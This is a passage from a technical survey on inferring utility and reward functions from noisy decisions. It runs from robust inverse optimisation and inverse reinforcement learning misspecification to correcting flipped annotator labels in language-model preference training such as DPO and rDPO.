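In their first experiment, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues simulated an agent with a linear objective who accepted any decision within 1 of the best. The analyst had ten records and already knew each weight to within 1. With ten decision variables and ten variables describing the situation, adding the ball reduced the average suboptimality loss on noise-free choices from 0.14 to 0.12, and the prediction loss from 0.61 to 0.56. With 50 of each, the suboptimality loss fell from 0.62 to 0.54, but the prediction loss stayed at about 1.4.

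They also tried minimising the prediction loss directly on the smaller problem. This predicted less well than the method with the ball, and with more than ten records the solver found no solution within its limit of 2,000 iterations. The prediction loss is consistent, but that helps little with so few records.

The ball was less useful for predicting the agent's actual, inexact decisions. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues changed the loss to ignore any shortfall within the agent's known margin. The method with the ball still had the lowest suboptimality loss, but its predictions were usually slightly worse than those of the method without it.

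In the second experiment, a consumer with an unknown quadratic utility function chose from zero to five units of each of ten products. The analyst had 20 records. The table compares the average losses on error-free choices with and without the ball.

| Problem with the data | Suboptimality loss without ball | Suboptimality loss with ball | Prediction loss without ball | Prediction loss with ball |
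|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexact purchases, all between zero and five units | 0.086 | 0.079 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Noise that can push records outside these limits | Unbounded | 0.040 | Unbounded | 0.24 |
| Exact purchases, but the true utility is not quadratic | 0.62 | 0.60 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The unprotected method failed when records could show impossible purchases. Suppose the consumer never buys a certain product, but noise makes the recorded quantity average −0.02. A candidate utility function in which the product is disliked then gives the records higher utility than anything the consumer could have bought. Strengthening the dislike lowers the loss without limit.

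The ball prevents this because it contains only possible decisions. But if the radius is smaller than the distance from the records to the nearest set of possible ones, the ball is empty and the method has no solution. In individual runs, the best radius was typically the smallest one that gave a non-empty ball. At that radius, the ball contains only the data with each impossible record moved to the nearest possible one. Much of the improvement may therefore come from correcting impossible records. The experiment did not compare the method with an ordinary fit to the corrected data.

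### Choosing the radius

The theoretical radius depends on ε₀ and on constants that the analyst rarely knows. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues instead chose the radius by cross-validation. They split the records into up to five parts, fitted the model to all but one part with radii from 0.0001 to 0.5, and found the radius with the lowest loss on the remaining part. They repeated this for each part and averaged the resulting radii.

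Cross-validation can detect overfitting, but not an error that all the records share. If every household over-reports bread by 0.1, the records held back for testing contain the same bias, and a radius close to zero may appear best. A radius chosen by cross-validation may therefore be smaller than ε₀, so the guarantee may not hold. Evidence about ε₀ has to come from outside the data, for instance by comparing a sample of survey answers with shop receipts.

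A radius that is too large makes the estimate insensitive to the data. With the linear shopper, the estimate stays at 0.72 for any radius between $1 and about $38, and then returns to 0.8. At $46 the ball contains every possible pattern of purchases, so the records don't affect the estimate. The guaranteed loss also rises with the radius. At θ = 0.72 it is 0.5 for a radius of $1 and 1.4 for $10, although the predictions are the same.

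### An uncertain noise law in a random utility model

An analyst can also draw a ball around an assumed noise law instead of around the data. Melo, Müller and Schlotter (2023), in *A Distributionally Robust Random Utility Model*, start from a best guess F for the distribution of the random terms in a random utility model. They then allow any distribution G whose divergence from F is at most ρ. One such divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under G of the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities. From these distributions, their model selects the one that maximises the agent's expected utility from the best option:

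max over G of E_G[maxⱼ (uⱼ + εⱼ)].

This is the most favourable noise distribution for the agent, so "robust" here does not mean protected against the worst case. Melo and colleagues suggest that the agent may have some control over the distribution of the random terms, or that the analyst may be unsure of it.

They prove that, once the analyst sets one option's utility to zero, exactly one set of utilities reproduces any observed choice shares in which every option is sometimes chosen. They call this identification with an unknown noise law, but the utilities are unique only after the analyst has fixed F, the type of divergence and ρ. Suppose an agent chooses A over B 83 per cent of the time, and F makes the two random terms independent standard normals. With ρ = 0, the utility gap is about 1.37. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence and ρ = 0.42, the same share implies a gap of 1. Both values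 of ρ fit the choices equally well.

In the most common application, the logit model, ρ does not affect the choice shares. The selected distribution reweights each draw from F only according to the utility of the best option in that draw. When F consists of independent Gumbel terms with a common spread, as in the logit model, that utility is statistically independent of which option is best, so the reweighting leaves the shares unchanged. In the simulations of Melo and colleagues, however, the share of the worst of four options rises from 5.2 per cent under logit to 21.6 per cent at ρ = 4.3. This contradicts their own theorem about choice probabilities, so the simulated shares are probably wrong.

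### Robust Afriat utilities

The linear and quadratic methods assume a parametric family. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*, instead draw a ball around the data in Afriat's construction. They study groups that share a budget and divide it so that no member could do better without another doing worse. Their main example is a radar operator inferring the aims of a group of drones.

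For each member of the group, noisy records may violate the Afriat inequalities, so Snow and Krishnamurthy add some slack r:

uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢ (pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ) + r).

The unprotected method finds the numbers uᵢ and λᵢ that need the least slack for the recorded decisions. The robust method minimises the largest expected slack over all distributions of decisions in the ball. The algorithm starts with a few possible datasets and finds the best numbers for them. It then finds the dataset that most strongly violates this solution, adds it to the list and repeats. For the simulated problem, the theoretical limit on the number of rounds is of order 10³³, but about ten were enough.

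Their simulations had three agents, each observed five times. *Distributionally Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Multi-Agent Coordinated Sensing* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2024), a shorter paper that preceded the 2025 one, reports that the robust method reduced the worst-case error from 0.90 to 0.46 but raised the average error slightly, from 0.063 to 0.069. The 2025 paper used different utility functions, and both errors fell. At a noise variance of 1, the average fell from 6.03 to 5.10 and the worst case from 6.53 to 5.72.

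These errors measure how far the predicted efficient decisions were from the true ones, so they don't show whether the estimated utility functions were closer to the truth. The worst-case guarantee also can't explain the improvement. The radius was 0.2, but the simulated noise typically moved the dataset more than ten times as far, so the true decisions were almost always outside the ball. In the 2025 results, the errors hardly changed when the noise variance rose from 0.5 to 3, which suggests something other than noise caused most of them.

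### A limited number of arbitrary errors

An analyst can assume a limit on the number of errors instead of their size. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) studies a learner who recommends an option in each round and then sees what an agent chose. The agent's objective is linear in d unknown weights. The learner's regret is the total utility that the agent would have lost by following the recommendations instead of its own choices. The agent's choice may be wrong in any way in up to C rounds, and the learner doesn't need to know C.

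Oki and Sakaue prove that the regret is at most of order (C + 1) d log d, regardless of the number of rounds. Earlier bounds for general sets of options, even without errors, either grew with the number of rounds or were finite but exponentially large. With ten weights and no errors, the earlier finite bound is about 10¹⁰ and the new one is about 23, ignoring constants. Without errors, no method can do better than order d.

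The result covers only M-convex sets of options. In these sets the agent picks whole units, and for any two options it can move each one a step towards the other by swapping one unit of one item for one unit of another. Examples are choosing exactly five products out of ten, or filling a hamper with 20 items when there are at most four of each kind. An ordinary budget usually doesn't qualify, because a shopper who gives up one loaf may be able to afford two bags of coffee.

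In an M-convex set, an option is optimal exactly when no single swap would improve it. If the shopper keeps item i when they could have swapped it for item j, then i is worth at least as much to them as j. The learner draws an arrow from i to j for each such comparison and recommends according to any ranking that agrees with the arrows. Whenever the recommendation differs from the shopper's choice, that choice adds at least one new arrow. Ten items form 45 pairs, so the learner can make at most 45 mistakes. For d items, Oki and Sakaue use a geometric argument to reduce the order of this bound from d² to d log d.

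Errors can produce a cycle of arrows, much like the cycles that violate the generalised axiom. If all the items have different values, correct choices never produce a cycle, so a cycle proves that at least one choice since the learner last started was wrong. The learner then discards all the arrows and starts again. This happens at most C times, which explains the factor C + 1. An error that creates no cycle may go unnoticed, but if it later leads to a bad recommendation, the shopper's correct choice will contradict it.

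This protection suits rare failures, such as a scanner that occasionally records the wrong hamper, but is much less useful for an agent with a steady error rate. If 5 per cent of choices are wrong, C is 500 after 10,000 rounds, and with ten items the bound is about 11,500, ignoring constants. That is more than one unit of regret per round. Regret in each round is already assumed to be limited to a constant, so the bound adds almost no information. Methods based on majority choices are better suited to such an agent.

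### Safe predictions from the wrong θ

The learner can make good recommendations without knowing the weights. With M-convex sets, only the ranking of the items matters, so a shopper who values three items at 3, 2 and 1 makes the same choices as one who values them at 100, 2 and 1. Oki and Sakaue point out that the learner cannot accurately infer any part of the weights that doesn't affect the optimal choice. The regret bound can therefore hold even if the learner doesn't know how much better the favourite item is. The two shoppers would choose differently if the shop offered two units of the second item in exchange for one of the first.

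The same problem affects the linear shopper whose θ is 0.65 and whose protected estimate is 0.72. At the recorded prices, the two values lead to the same predictions. Now suppose bread costs $3.50 and coffee $1.50. A shopper prefers bread at these prices only if θ exceeds 0.7, so the estimate predicts that the shopper will buy only bread, when they will buy only coffee. If a shopping assistant spent the $50 on bread, the shopper would get about a fifth less utility than from coffee. The ball did not protect against this because it allowed for errors in the purchases but not for new prices.

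A larger radius would not help, since the records fit θ = 0.65 and θ = 0.72 equally well. But purchases at the new prices would show that θ is at most 0.7, as long as the errors were too small to hide which good the shopper mainly bought.

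## Measuring the damage when the assumed noise law is wrong

Many analysts assume a noise law, usually the logit, and use the utility function that fits best. If the assumed law is wrong, the harm depends on how the real noise differs from it and on what the estimate is used for.

The earlier shopper with θ = 0.6 answers offers with tipping points spread evenly between 0 and 1, and takes the wrong basket 30 per cent of the time however easy the choice is. With unlimited data, maximum score finds 0.6, but a logit model, which assumes that errors become rarer as the tipping point moves away from θ, gives an estimate of about 0.57. The logit estimate is too low because errors on easy offers count as strong evidence in that model, and the easiest offers here have tipping points near zero, where every error is a choice of coffee. The damage is small if the analyst only wants to know which basket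 the shopper prefers, because 0.57 and 0.6 imply different preferences on only three offers in a hundred.

Such errors can be harder to trace when agents plan ahead. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour over time. The analyst observes what the agent does in different situations, assumes a rule that connects rewards to actions, and looks for rewards that would produce the observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust believe the largest published application is by Google Maps, which used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

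### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which wrong assumptions an analyst can afford. Let R be the agent's reward function, g the rule that really turns rewards into behaviour, and f the rule that the analyst assumes. With unlimited data, the analyst sees the behaviour g(R) exactly and picks a reward function R′ that would produce the same behaviour under the assumed rule:

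f(R′) = g(R).

Suppose an agent with reward R follows the real choice rule, and let R′ be any reward that would produce the same behaviour under the assumed rule. The assumed rule is robust to the real one if, for every R, at least one such R′ exists and all of them are equivalent to R. Skalse and Abate consider two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires R and R′ to have the same best policies, and the stricter requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

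Only three kinds of change to a reward function, alone or combined, preserve the whole ranking. The first multiplies all rewards by a positive number. The second shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. The third, potential shaping, adds reward when the agent enters a situation and subtracts an offsetting amount when it leaves. If γ is the discount rate, meaning the value today of one unit of reward next period, the agent gains γΦ on entry and loses Φ one period later, so the two cancel when valued at the moment of entry.

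The table shows which errors the three standard models are robust to. The Boltzmann model applies the logit to plans. The agent usually takes the action with the highest long-run value, and the spread s determines how often it takes another. In the causal entropy model, the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

| Assumed model | Errors that still give the right best policies | Errors that still give the right ranking of all policies |
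|---|---|---|
| The agent always acts optimally | None | None, and even a correct model does not reveal the ranking |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong spread |
| Causal entropy | A wrong weight on the bonus, and others with no simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus |

Inference under the optimality model is correct only if the observed actions are exactly the best ones. Inference under the Boltzmann model is much less sensitive to a wrong noise assumption. Suppose three actions are worth 3, 2 and 0, and the agent takes the best one 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. A Boltzmann agent would take the second action more often than the third. An analyst who assumes the Boltzmann model still identifies the best action, but concludes that the other two are equally good. If the best action became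 unavailable, the estimate would not help in choosing between them.

The tolerance for the best policies resembles the condition behind maximum score, that the better option is chosen more than half the time. But the theorem allows a reward function of any form, which can reproduce any pattern of choice frequencies. The shopper who errs on 30 per cent of offers has a single θ, and no combination of θ and s reproduces their choice frequencies, which is why the logit estimate could miss 0.6.

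Assuming the wrong noise spread is the standard example of a harmless error. If the analyst assumes s = 0.2 when the true value is 0.1, every estimated reward doubles and the ranking stays the same.

Assuming the wrong discount rate can lead an assistant to act against the agent's preferences. Suppose an agent can have one treat today or a different treat next week, and values each at 1 when it arrives. With γ = 0.9, next week's treat is worth 0.9 today, so the agent prefers today's by 0.1. With s = 0.1, it takes today's treat 73 per cent of the time. An analyst who knows s and the value of today's treat, but assumes γ = 0.5, infers the other treat's value r from 1 − 0.5r = 0.1, which gives r = 1.8. An assistant that used this estimate with the correct discount rate would value next week's treat at 1.62 today and make the agent wait. If both treats were available today, the agent would be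 indifferent, but the assistant would strongly favour the second.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects every behavioural model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, unless the agent's actions have no effect on what happens next. It arises because a bonus that cancels at one discount rate does not cancel at another. An analyst who is wrong about how actions lead to outcomes faces the same problem. An analyst who knows enough about the reward function can avoid it. For instance, if only one event carries any reward, the discount rate doesn't affect which policies are best.

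Errors of this kind are likely in practice. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most work in the field assumes a constant discount rate, although behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, meaning they are most impatient about short delays.

### From tiny biases to large errors

The result on discount rates depends on requiring exactly the same best policies. Skalse and Abate expect a slightly wrong discount rate to give similar policies, but their 2023 paper does not measure how similar. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan study how far the estimated θ can be from the true one when the assumed behaviour is close to the real behaviour in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets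 of action probabilities.

The first result applies when actions vary continuously. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, but whose θ the analyst gets badly wrong. The squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two permitted values of θ, so it can be arbitrarily large if the range of permitted values is unbounded.

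In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, preferring low numbers when θ is near 0 and high ones when it is near 1. The true θ is near 0, but the analyst sees a single choice, a number close to 1, and infers that θ is near 1. The inference fails because, when θ is near 0, this person is a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number from a tiny interval around the observed one. If the interval is a trillionth wide, the person still picks from it only about once in 1,700 choices, so this departure from the model barely changes their overall behaviour.

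This happens only if the analyst is very unlucky. An analyst who recorded the person's choices on many occasions would see mostly low numbers and estimate θ correctly. The construction places the quirk exactly where the data happen to be, and Hong and colleagues themselves call it adversarial and unlikely in practice.

Their second answer is a bound. It requires strong log-concavity: as θ moves away from the value that best explains an action, the log-probability of that action must fall at least as fast as a parabola with curvature c. With unlimited data, the argument takes three steps:

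1. Let D be the divergence between the person's behaviour and what the assumed model predicts at the true θ. No model can fit the behaviour better than the person's own probabilities, so no estimate improves on the average log-likelihood at the true θ by more than D.
2. If the estimate lies a distance d from the true θ, log-concavity implies that it improves the average log-likelihood by at least cd²/2.
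3. Therefore cd²/2 ≤ D, or d² ≤ 2D/c.

This version requires only the assumed model to be log-concave. Hong and colleagues state the bound for finite datasets, but their proof drops a term by treating it as a divergence, which cannot be negative. The term averages over actions taken at a different θ from the one it evaluates, so it is not a divergence and can be negative.

The bound on the squared error, d², is linear in D, so the error in θ can grow like the square root of D. But when the model's probabilities are off by a small amount, D is proportional to the square of that amount, so the limit on the error is proportional to the amount itself. The bound also depends on the constant c, which for a logit choice between two options is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one option. The constant is 20 times smaller when the agent chooses one option 99 per cent of the time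 than when it does so 73 per cent of the time, which makes the bound on d² 20 times larger. A wrong noise law can therefore cause the largest errors when an analyst infers utilities from rare mistakes.

Log-concavity can fail even without an adversary. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A person who goes up could have a low θ or a high one, and a small error in the model might move the estimate from one to the other.

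When the assumed discount rate is wrong, D is also bounded by a multiple of the error in the rate, but that multiple can be very large. With five actions, rewards of at most 4, an assumed rate of 0.98 and a true rate of 0.97, D can be as high as about 670. By comparison, D is only 4.6 if a person always takes an action that the model gives a 1 per cent chance. The evidence that ordinary biases do limited damage therefore has to come from experiments.

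Hong and colleagues' simplest experiments use grids in which an agent can walk past traps to a distant goal worth θ = 3 or stop at a nearer point worth 1. On 30 per cent of moves, the agent goes in an unintended direction. Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated the chance of these unintended moves, and others who discounted the future too heavily. In both cases, the error in θ grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

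They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. θ was the pad's position, and the simulated players either misjudged the strength of their engines or had not finished learning the game. Finally, ten real people played, and they tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a single policy to imitate all ten, then tried a series of assumed models that ranged from near-perfect play to this imitation. The closer the assumed model was to the imitation, the smaller the error in θ.

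These results are encouraging but narrow. Each experiment estimated a single number, and the assumed models of the human players differed from the true model only in how much near-perfect play they included.

### The right kind of bias in the wrong amount

Analysts may know that people are short-sighted, but they rarely know how short-sighted people are. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested whether an approximate model of a bias is better than none. They simulated agents with known reward functions and biases such as optimism, loss aversion, an illusion of control over chance events, and several forms of short-sightedness. Their main test used 20 randomly generated environments with 64 possible reward functions each. They scored an analyst by the probability assigned to the true reward function after watching the agent.

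When the analyst assumed Boltzmann noise and the agent had a systematic bias, the inference was often worse than ignoring the behaviour. Random noise tends to average out over a long record, but a bias pushes the estimate in the same direction each time. Suppose that at each step the assumed model makes the observed action 1.5 times as likely under a wrong reward function as under the true one. After 30 steps, the analyst favours the wrong one by odds of about 190,000 to 1.

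In one of the paper's grids, for example, a short-sighted agent looks only a few steps ahead, so it walks to a small reward nearby and never considers a larger one further away. The Boltzmann model can explain this choice only if the nearby reward is almost as large as the distant one.

In many cases, an analyst who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong degree did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. Some agents ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, while others discounted the future too steeply. Mistaking one type for the other was still better than assuming Boltzmann noise. Since all the agents were simulated, the analyst's list of biases was sure to include something close to the truth, which is less certain with real people.

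Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can make behaviour more informative, provided the analyst models it correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all of them, which revealed almost nothing about the driver's reward function. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, but only if speed mattered enough, so observing this driver removed about half the analyst's uncertainty.

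### When noise depends on effort

People also make more mistakes when a question is hard, dull or unimportant. The logit model captures only part of this, because it assumes that two questions with the same utility gap produce the same error rate. Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, let people decide how much effort each question deserves. If E is the probability that someone makes enough effort to choose the lottery they prefer,

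Pr(chooses the riskier lottery) = E × Pr(prefers it) + (1 − E) × ½.

E rises with the difference between the lotteries' expected payoffs. It also depends on how complex the question is and how many questions the person has already answered. Each person's risk aversion also varies randomly around a stable value.

Random answers pull the average number of risky choices towards half the number of questions. Suppose an attentive person would choose the riskier lottery in four out of five questions. If E is 0.6, they choose it 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 3.4 times on average and appear more cautious than they are. Someone who would choose it only once when attentive does so 1.6 times on average and appears bolder. The direction of the bias therefore depends on both the person and the list of questions. Repeating the same list does not remove the bias, because it shifts the person's average in the same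 direction each time.

Belzil and Jagelka applied the model to 1,224 Canadian students in their last year of high school, each of whom made 55 choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. The experimenters paid each student for one choice picked at random. Thirty of the choices came in easy lists, where the chance of the higher prize rose by a tenth each time. The other 25 came in harder lists with no such pattern. Almost 90 per cent of students never switched back and forth within an easy list, while two thirds switched back and forth on the harder ones. Three of the easy questions offered two guaranteed sums, one larger than the other. No degree of risk aversion explains taking the smaller sum, so these choices help to separate inattention from fluctuating preferences.

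The risk-aversion coefficient is zero for someone who cares only about the average payoff and rises with caution. Ignoring effort biased the estimate for the median student by about 50 per cent on the harder questions but made little difference on the easy ones. When Belzil and Jagelka fitted a single coefficient to everyone's choices on both types of question, they obtained 0.67 with effort in the model and 1.1 without it.

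The difference is large enough to change advice. Consider an even chance of $20 or $80, which pays $50 on average. Someone with a coefficient of 0.67 values it at about $43, and someone with a coefficient of 1.1 at about $39. An adviser who used 1.1 for a client whose coefficient is 0.67 might recommend a certain $41 over the gamble, though the client would prefer the gamble. Belzil and Jagelka note that Dutch law now requires pension funds to measure their members' risk preferences.

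Nobody observed the students' true risk aversion, so the 50 per cent is a difference between two models. The model with effort has some independent support. Its estimates predicted the same students' choices on five further questions with six lotteries each, and its estimates of effort predicted their scores on a low-stakes numeracy test. Economists disagree about whether to add the remaining noise to the utility of each lottery or to the risk-aversion coefficient, but once the model included effort, both methods gave the same distribution of risk aversion.

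### When attention has a price

In Belzil and Jagelka's model, people who make too little effort choose at random. They might instead fall back on whatever usually works. Theories of rational inattention assume that an agent doesn't know exactly how good its options are, and decides how much to find out by weighing the benefit against a cost λ per unit of information. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, start from the standard formula for such an agent. With two options x and y, it is

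log-odds of choosing x = (vₓ − vᵧ)/λ + log(Pₓ/Pᵧ),

where vₓ and vᵧ are the actual payoffs, and Pₓ and Pᵧ are the probabilities with which the agent expects to choose each option before learning anything about them.

The first term is an ordinary logit with spread λ. The second is a bias towards the option that the agent expects to be better. Suppose x is better than y by 1, λ is 1, and the agent expects to choose x only 20 per cent of the time. The odds of choosing x are 0.25 × 2.72 = 0.68, so the agent chooses the better option about 40 per cent of the time. A logit model with the correct spread would rank x below y, and so would any method that relies on majorities. The agent has still acted sensibly, because finding out more would not have been worth the effort.

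Wang (2026), in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, shows how to infer both tastes and the cost of attention from choices. The analyst needs one observed variable that changes the payoff and another that changes only the cost of information. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, these are the wage and the clarity of the task description. Among tasks with equally clear descriptions, the share of workers who accept rises with the wage, and the curve of this share against the wage gives the distribution of the lowest wage workers will accept. The average, spread and higher moments of that distribution determine the cost of information and the effect of wages on utility. The analyst can then remove the effect of inattention from the curve to find the distribution of tastes without assuming its shape.

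Wang assumes that workers know how tastes are distributed and that tastes are unrelated to either variable. The method also relies on some tasks having information costs close to zero. Kristensen and Zhu don't need near-zero costs, and they allow the agent's beliefs to be wrong and unknown to the analyst. If enough observed variables shift payoffs, beliefs and costs separately, the analyst can still identify these effects. If agents also differ in ways that the analyst doesn't observe, the analyst can't identify their full beliefs without assuming that those beliefs are not too far from the truth.

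Ignoring attention could cause serious errors in estimating workers' preferences on Mechanical Turk. At Wang's estimated information costs, a worker accepts an average task 2.6 per cent of the time, compared with a predicted 12.9 per cent if information were free. An analyst who assumed that workers already understood every task would conclude that hardly anyone wanted the work, when many were put off by not knowing what it involved. The analyst would also overrate the importance of pay. The wage elasticity, roughly the percentage increase in acceptances when pay rises by 1 per cent, is 0.29 at the estimated costs but only 0.04 with free information.

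### A sensitivity check

An analyst can't usually prove that a noise law is right, but can find out which conclusions depend on it:

1. Write down the decisions that the estimate will inform, such as which basket to recommend or which pension to offer.
2. List several noise laws that are plausible for this agent and differ in ways that could affect those decisions. Logit and probit are usually too similar to be a sufficient test. Better additions are a constant error rate, errors that increase with complexity, a systematic bias of uncertain size, and a costly-attention model.
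3. Refit the utility function and the noise parameters together under each law. Discard a law only if the data clearly contradict it, since several may fit about equally well.
4. Compare the decisions that the fitted models recommend. The parameters themselves may not be comparable, because a different law can change the scale of utility.
5. Report the decisions on which all the remaining models agree. For each of the others, name the assumption on which it depends.

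Similarly, O'Donoghue and colleagues tested for stable preferences under several sets of assumptions about noise and compared the results.

For the shopper who errs on 30 per cent of offers, the logit estimate is 0.57 and the maximum score estimate is 0.6. Both estimates rank basket B above basket A (tipping point 0.613), and four loaves and two bags above two loaves and three bags (tipping point 0.37). They give opposite rankings for an offer with a tipping point of 0.585, so the analyst should report that this recommendation depends on how errors vary with the difficulty of the choice. Both coefficients imply that a guaranteed $45 is better than the gamble between $20 and $80 and that a guaranteed $35 is worse, but they give opposite rankings for $41.

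Agreement among the noise laws is more reassuring when the laws are more varied. But every model on the list may share an assumption that choices can't test, such as that the agent seeks utility, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed agent avoids it. Choices alone also don't reveal the effect of an attractive bread display, but the analyst can calculate how strong it would have to be to change each decision. If the estimate of θ is 0.6, the display would have to account for more than 0.23 of it to reverse the ranking of the baskets with four loaves and two bags and with two loaves and three bags. The ranking of A and B is much more fragile. If an equally attractive coffee display had lowered the estimate by just 0.014, the shopper would really prefer A. The analyst could look for such effects by comparing the shopper's purchases in shops with and without the displays.

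## Learning rewards from human comparisons

Developers who train language models on human comparisons usually assume a logit as well. An annotator reads a prompt x and two answers, y and y′, and picks the better one. The developers then fit a neural network r, called a reward model, which serves as the utility function:

Pr(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))).

They choose the network's parameters to minimise the average of log(1 + exp(−g)), where g is the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, this is maximum likelihood estimation of a logit choice model.

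Next, the developers adjust the language model to produce answers with high rewards. They charge a penalty β for each unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model they started with. If the starting model gives answer y with probability π₀(y|x), the best new probabilities are proportional to

π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method from 2023, combines the two stages by solving this formula for the rewards. Any language model π implies the rewards β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), up to a constant for each prompt. Developers can put these rewards into the logit loss and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

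### Weak preferences or flipped labels?

Suppose annotators choose answer A over answer B 80 per cent of the time. Under the logit link, the reward gap is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. But suppose annotators misclick or lose concentration, so that 10 per cent of the labels show the opposite of what they meant. If p is the chance that an annotator means to choose A, then

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.8,

which gives p = 0.875 and a gap of log 7 = 1.95. More comparisons of A and B would measure the 80 per cent more precisely without showing which gap is right. It is also possible that eight annotators in ten always prefer A and the other two always prefer B, in which case nobody made an error and the 80 per cent says nothing about how strongly anyone feels. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify the mix of preferences among annotators, and that rankings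 of three or more answers are necessary.

Flipped labels shrink large reward gaps more than small ones, so no choice of β can correct the error, as lowering it could if every gap were too small by the same factor. Suppose that 10 per cent of labels are wrong, that an answer with a serious mistake loses to one without it in 89 per cent of the recorded comparisons, and that an answer with slightly clumsy wording loses to a better-worded one in 60 per cent. An analyst who ignores the flips estimates the gaps at 2.09 and 0.41, but the true gaps are 4.37 and 0.51. If rewards add up, six small improvements in wording appear to outweigh the serious mistake, although it would really take nine. The trained model would then make serious mistakes too often.

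*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) treats flipped labels and uncertain preferences as separate kinds of noise. It cites estimates that more than 25 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons, are noisy. If all of this noise were random flipping, even the best answer could win no more than 75 per cent of its comparisons.

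Their main theorem covers which answer is better, but not by how much. It assumes that the two kinds of training example form well-separated clusters and that training stops after a limited number of steps. The trained model then ranks almost all new pairs correctly, even without a correction for the flips, as long as the flip rate is below one half by a margin of order √(log N/N), where N is the number of comparisons. Random flips can therefore distort the reward gaps between answers while leaving the ranking intact.

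### Correcting for a known flip rate

If the developers know the flip rate ε, they can recover the intended choice probability p from the recorded one, q:

p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

In practice most pairs appear only once, so there is no q to correct, and developers correct the loss instead. Let ℓ(A) be the ordinary loss when the label favours A, and ℓ(B) the loss when it favours B. For a label that favours A, the method known as rDPO uses

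[(1 − ε) ℓ(A) − ε ℓ(B)] / (1 − 2ε),

and for a label that favours B it swaps ℓ(A) and ℓ(B). Suppose the annotator meant A. The label favours A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε, so the average corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)² − ε²] ℓ(A) / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(A).

On average, then, the correction gives the loss that clean labels would have given.

A simpler method, cDPO, replaces each label with a weighted mixture of the two possible labels. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes it as a way to reduce the damage from incorrect labels. cDPO does this by making the model less confident, which shrinks the estimated gap when correcting for the noise should widen it. For an observed win rate of 80 per cent and ε = 0.1, the cDPO loss is lowest at a choice probability of 0.74, which corresponds to a gap of 1.05. The true gap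 is 1.95.

The rDPO correction becomes useless as the flip rate ε approaches one half. At one half, every pair has a recorded win rate of 50 per cent, whatever the annotators prefer. Below one half, the correction divides by 1 − 2ε, which magnifies sampling error. For closely matched answers, the developers need about 1.6 times as many comparisons at a flip rate of 10 per cent as with clean labels, 25 times as many at 40 per cent and 100 times as many at 45 per cent.

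Errors in ε grow in the same way. With a flip rate of 45 per cent, a pair with p = 0.875 has a recorded win rate of 53.75 per cent. Developers who assume a flip rate of 43 per cent estimate p at 0.77, and those who assume 47 per cent get 1.125, which is too large to be a probability.

A further problem with rDPO is that a network flexible enough to fit each label separately can lower the loss without limit by becoming ever more certain of every recorded choice, including the wrong ones. In ordinary DPO, a comparison pushes up the gap in favour of the recorded choice in proportion to 1 − p̂, where p̂ is the probability that the model gives to that choice, so the push fades as the model becomes confident. According to *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), rDPO adds a constant ε/(1 − 2ε) to 1 − p̂. This constant is 0.125 at a flip rate of 10 per cent and 2 at 40 per cent,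 and it doesn't fade as the model becomes confident. Opposing labels cancel the extra push when the same kind of pair appears many times, but not if the network can fit each label separately.

Other methods also lose accuracy at high flip rates. In simulations with a correct logit model, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the relative error of its own method rose from 0.285 to 0.612 as the flip rate rose from 20 to 40 per cent. The error of a rival method that models a constant flip rate rose from 0.289 to 0.634.

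### When the data reveal the flip rate

We can't identify ε from one pair, but we can from a chain of comparisons if the link is known. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each 80 per cent of the time. With a logit link and no flips, A should beat C 94.1 per cent of the time. If 10 per cent of labels are wrong, the reward gap between A and C is 3.9, and the recorded win rate should be 88.4 per cent. A few hundred comparisons of A and C would usually be enough to distinguish the two cases, provided that the 80 per cent rates are accurate.

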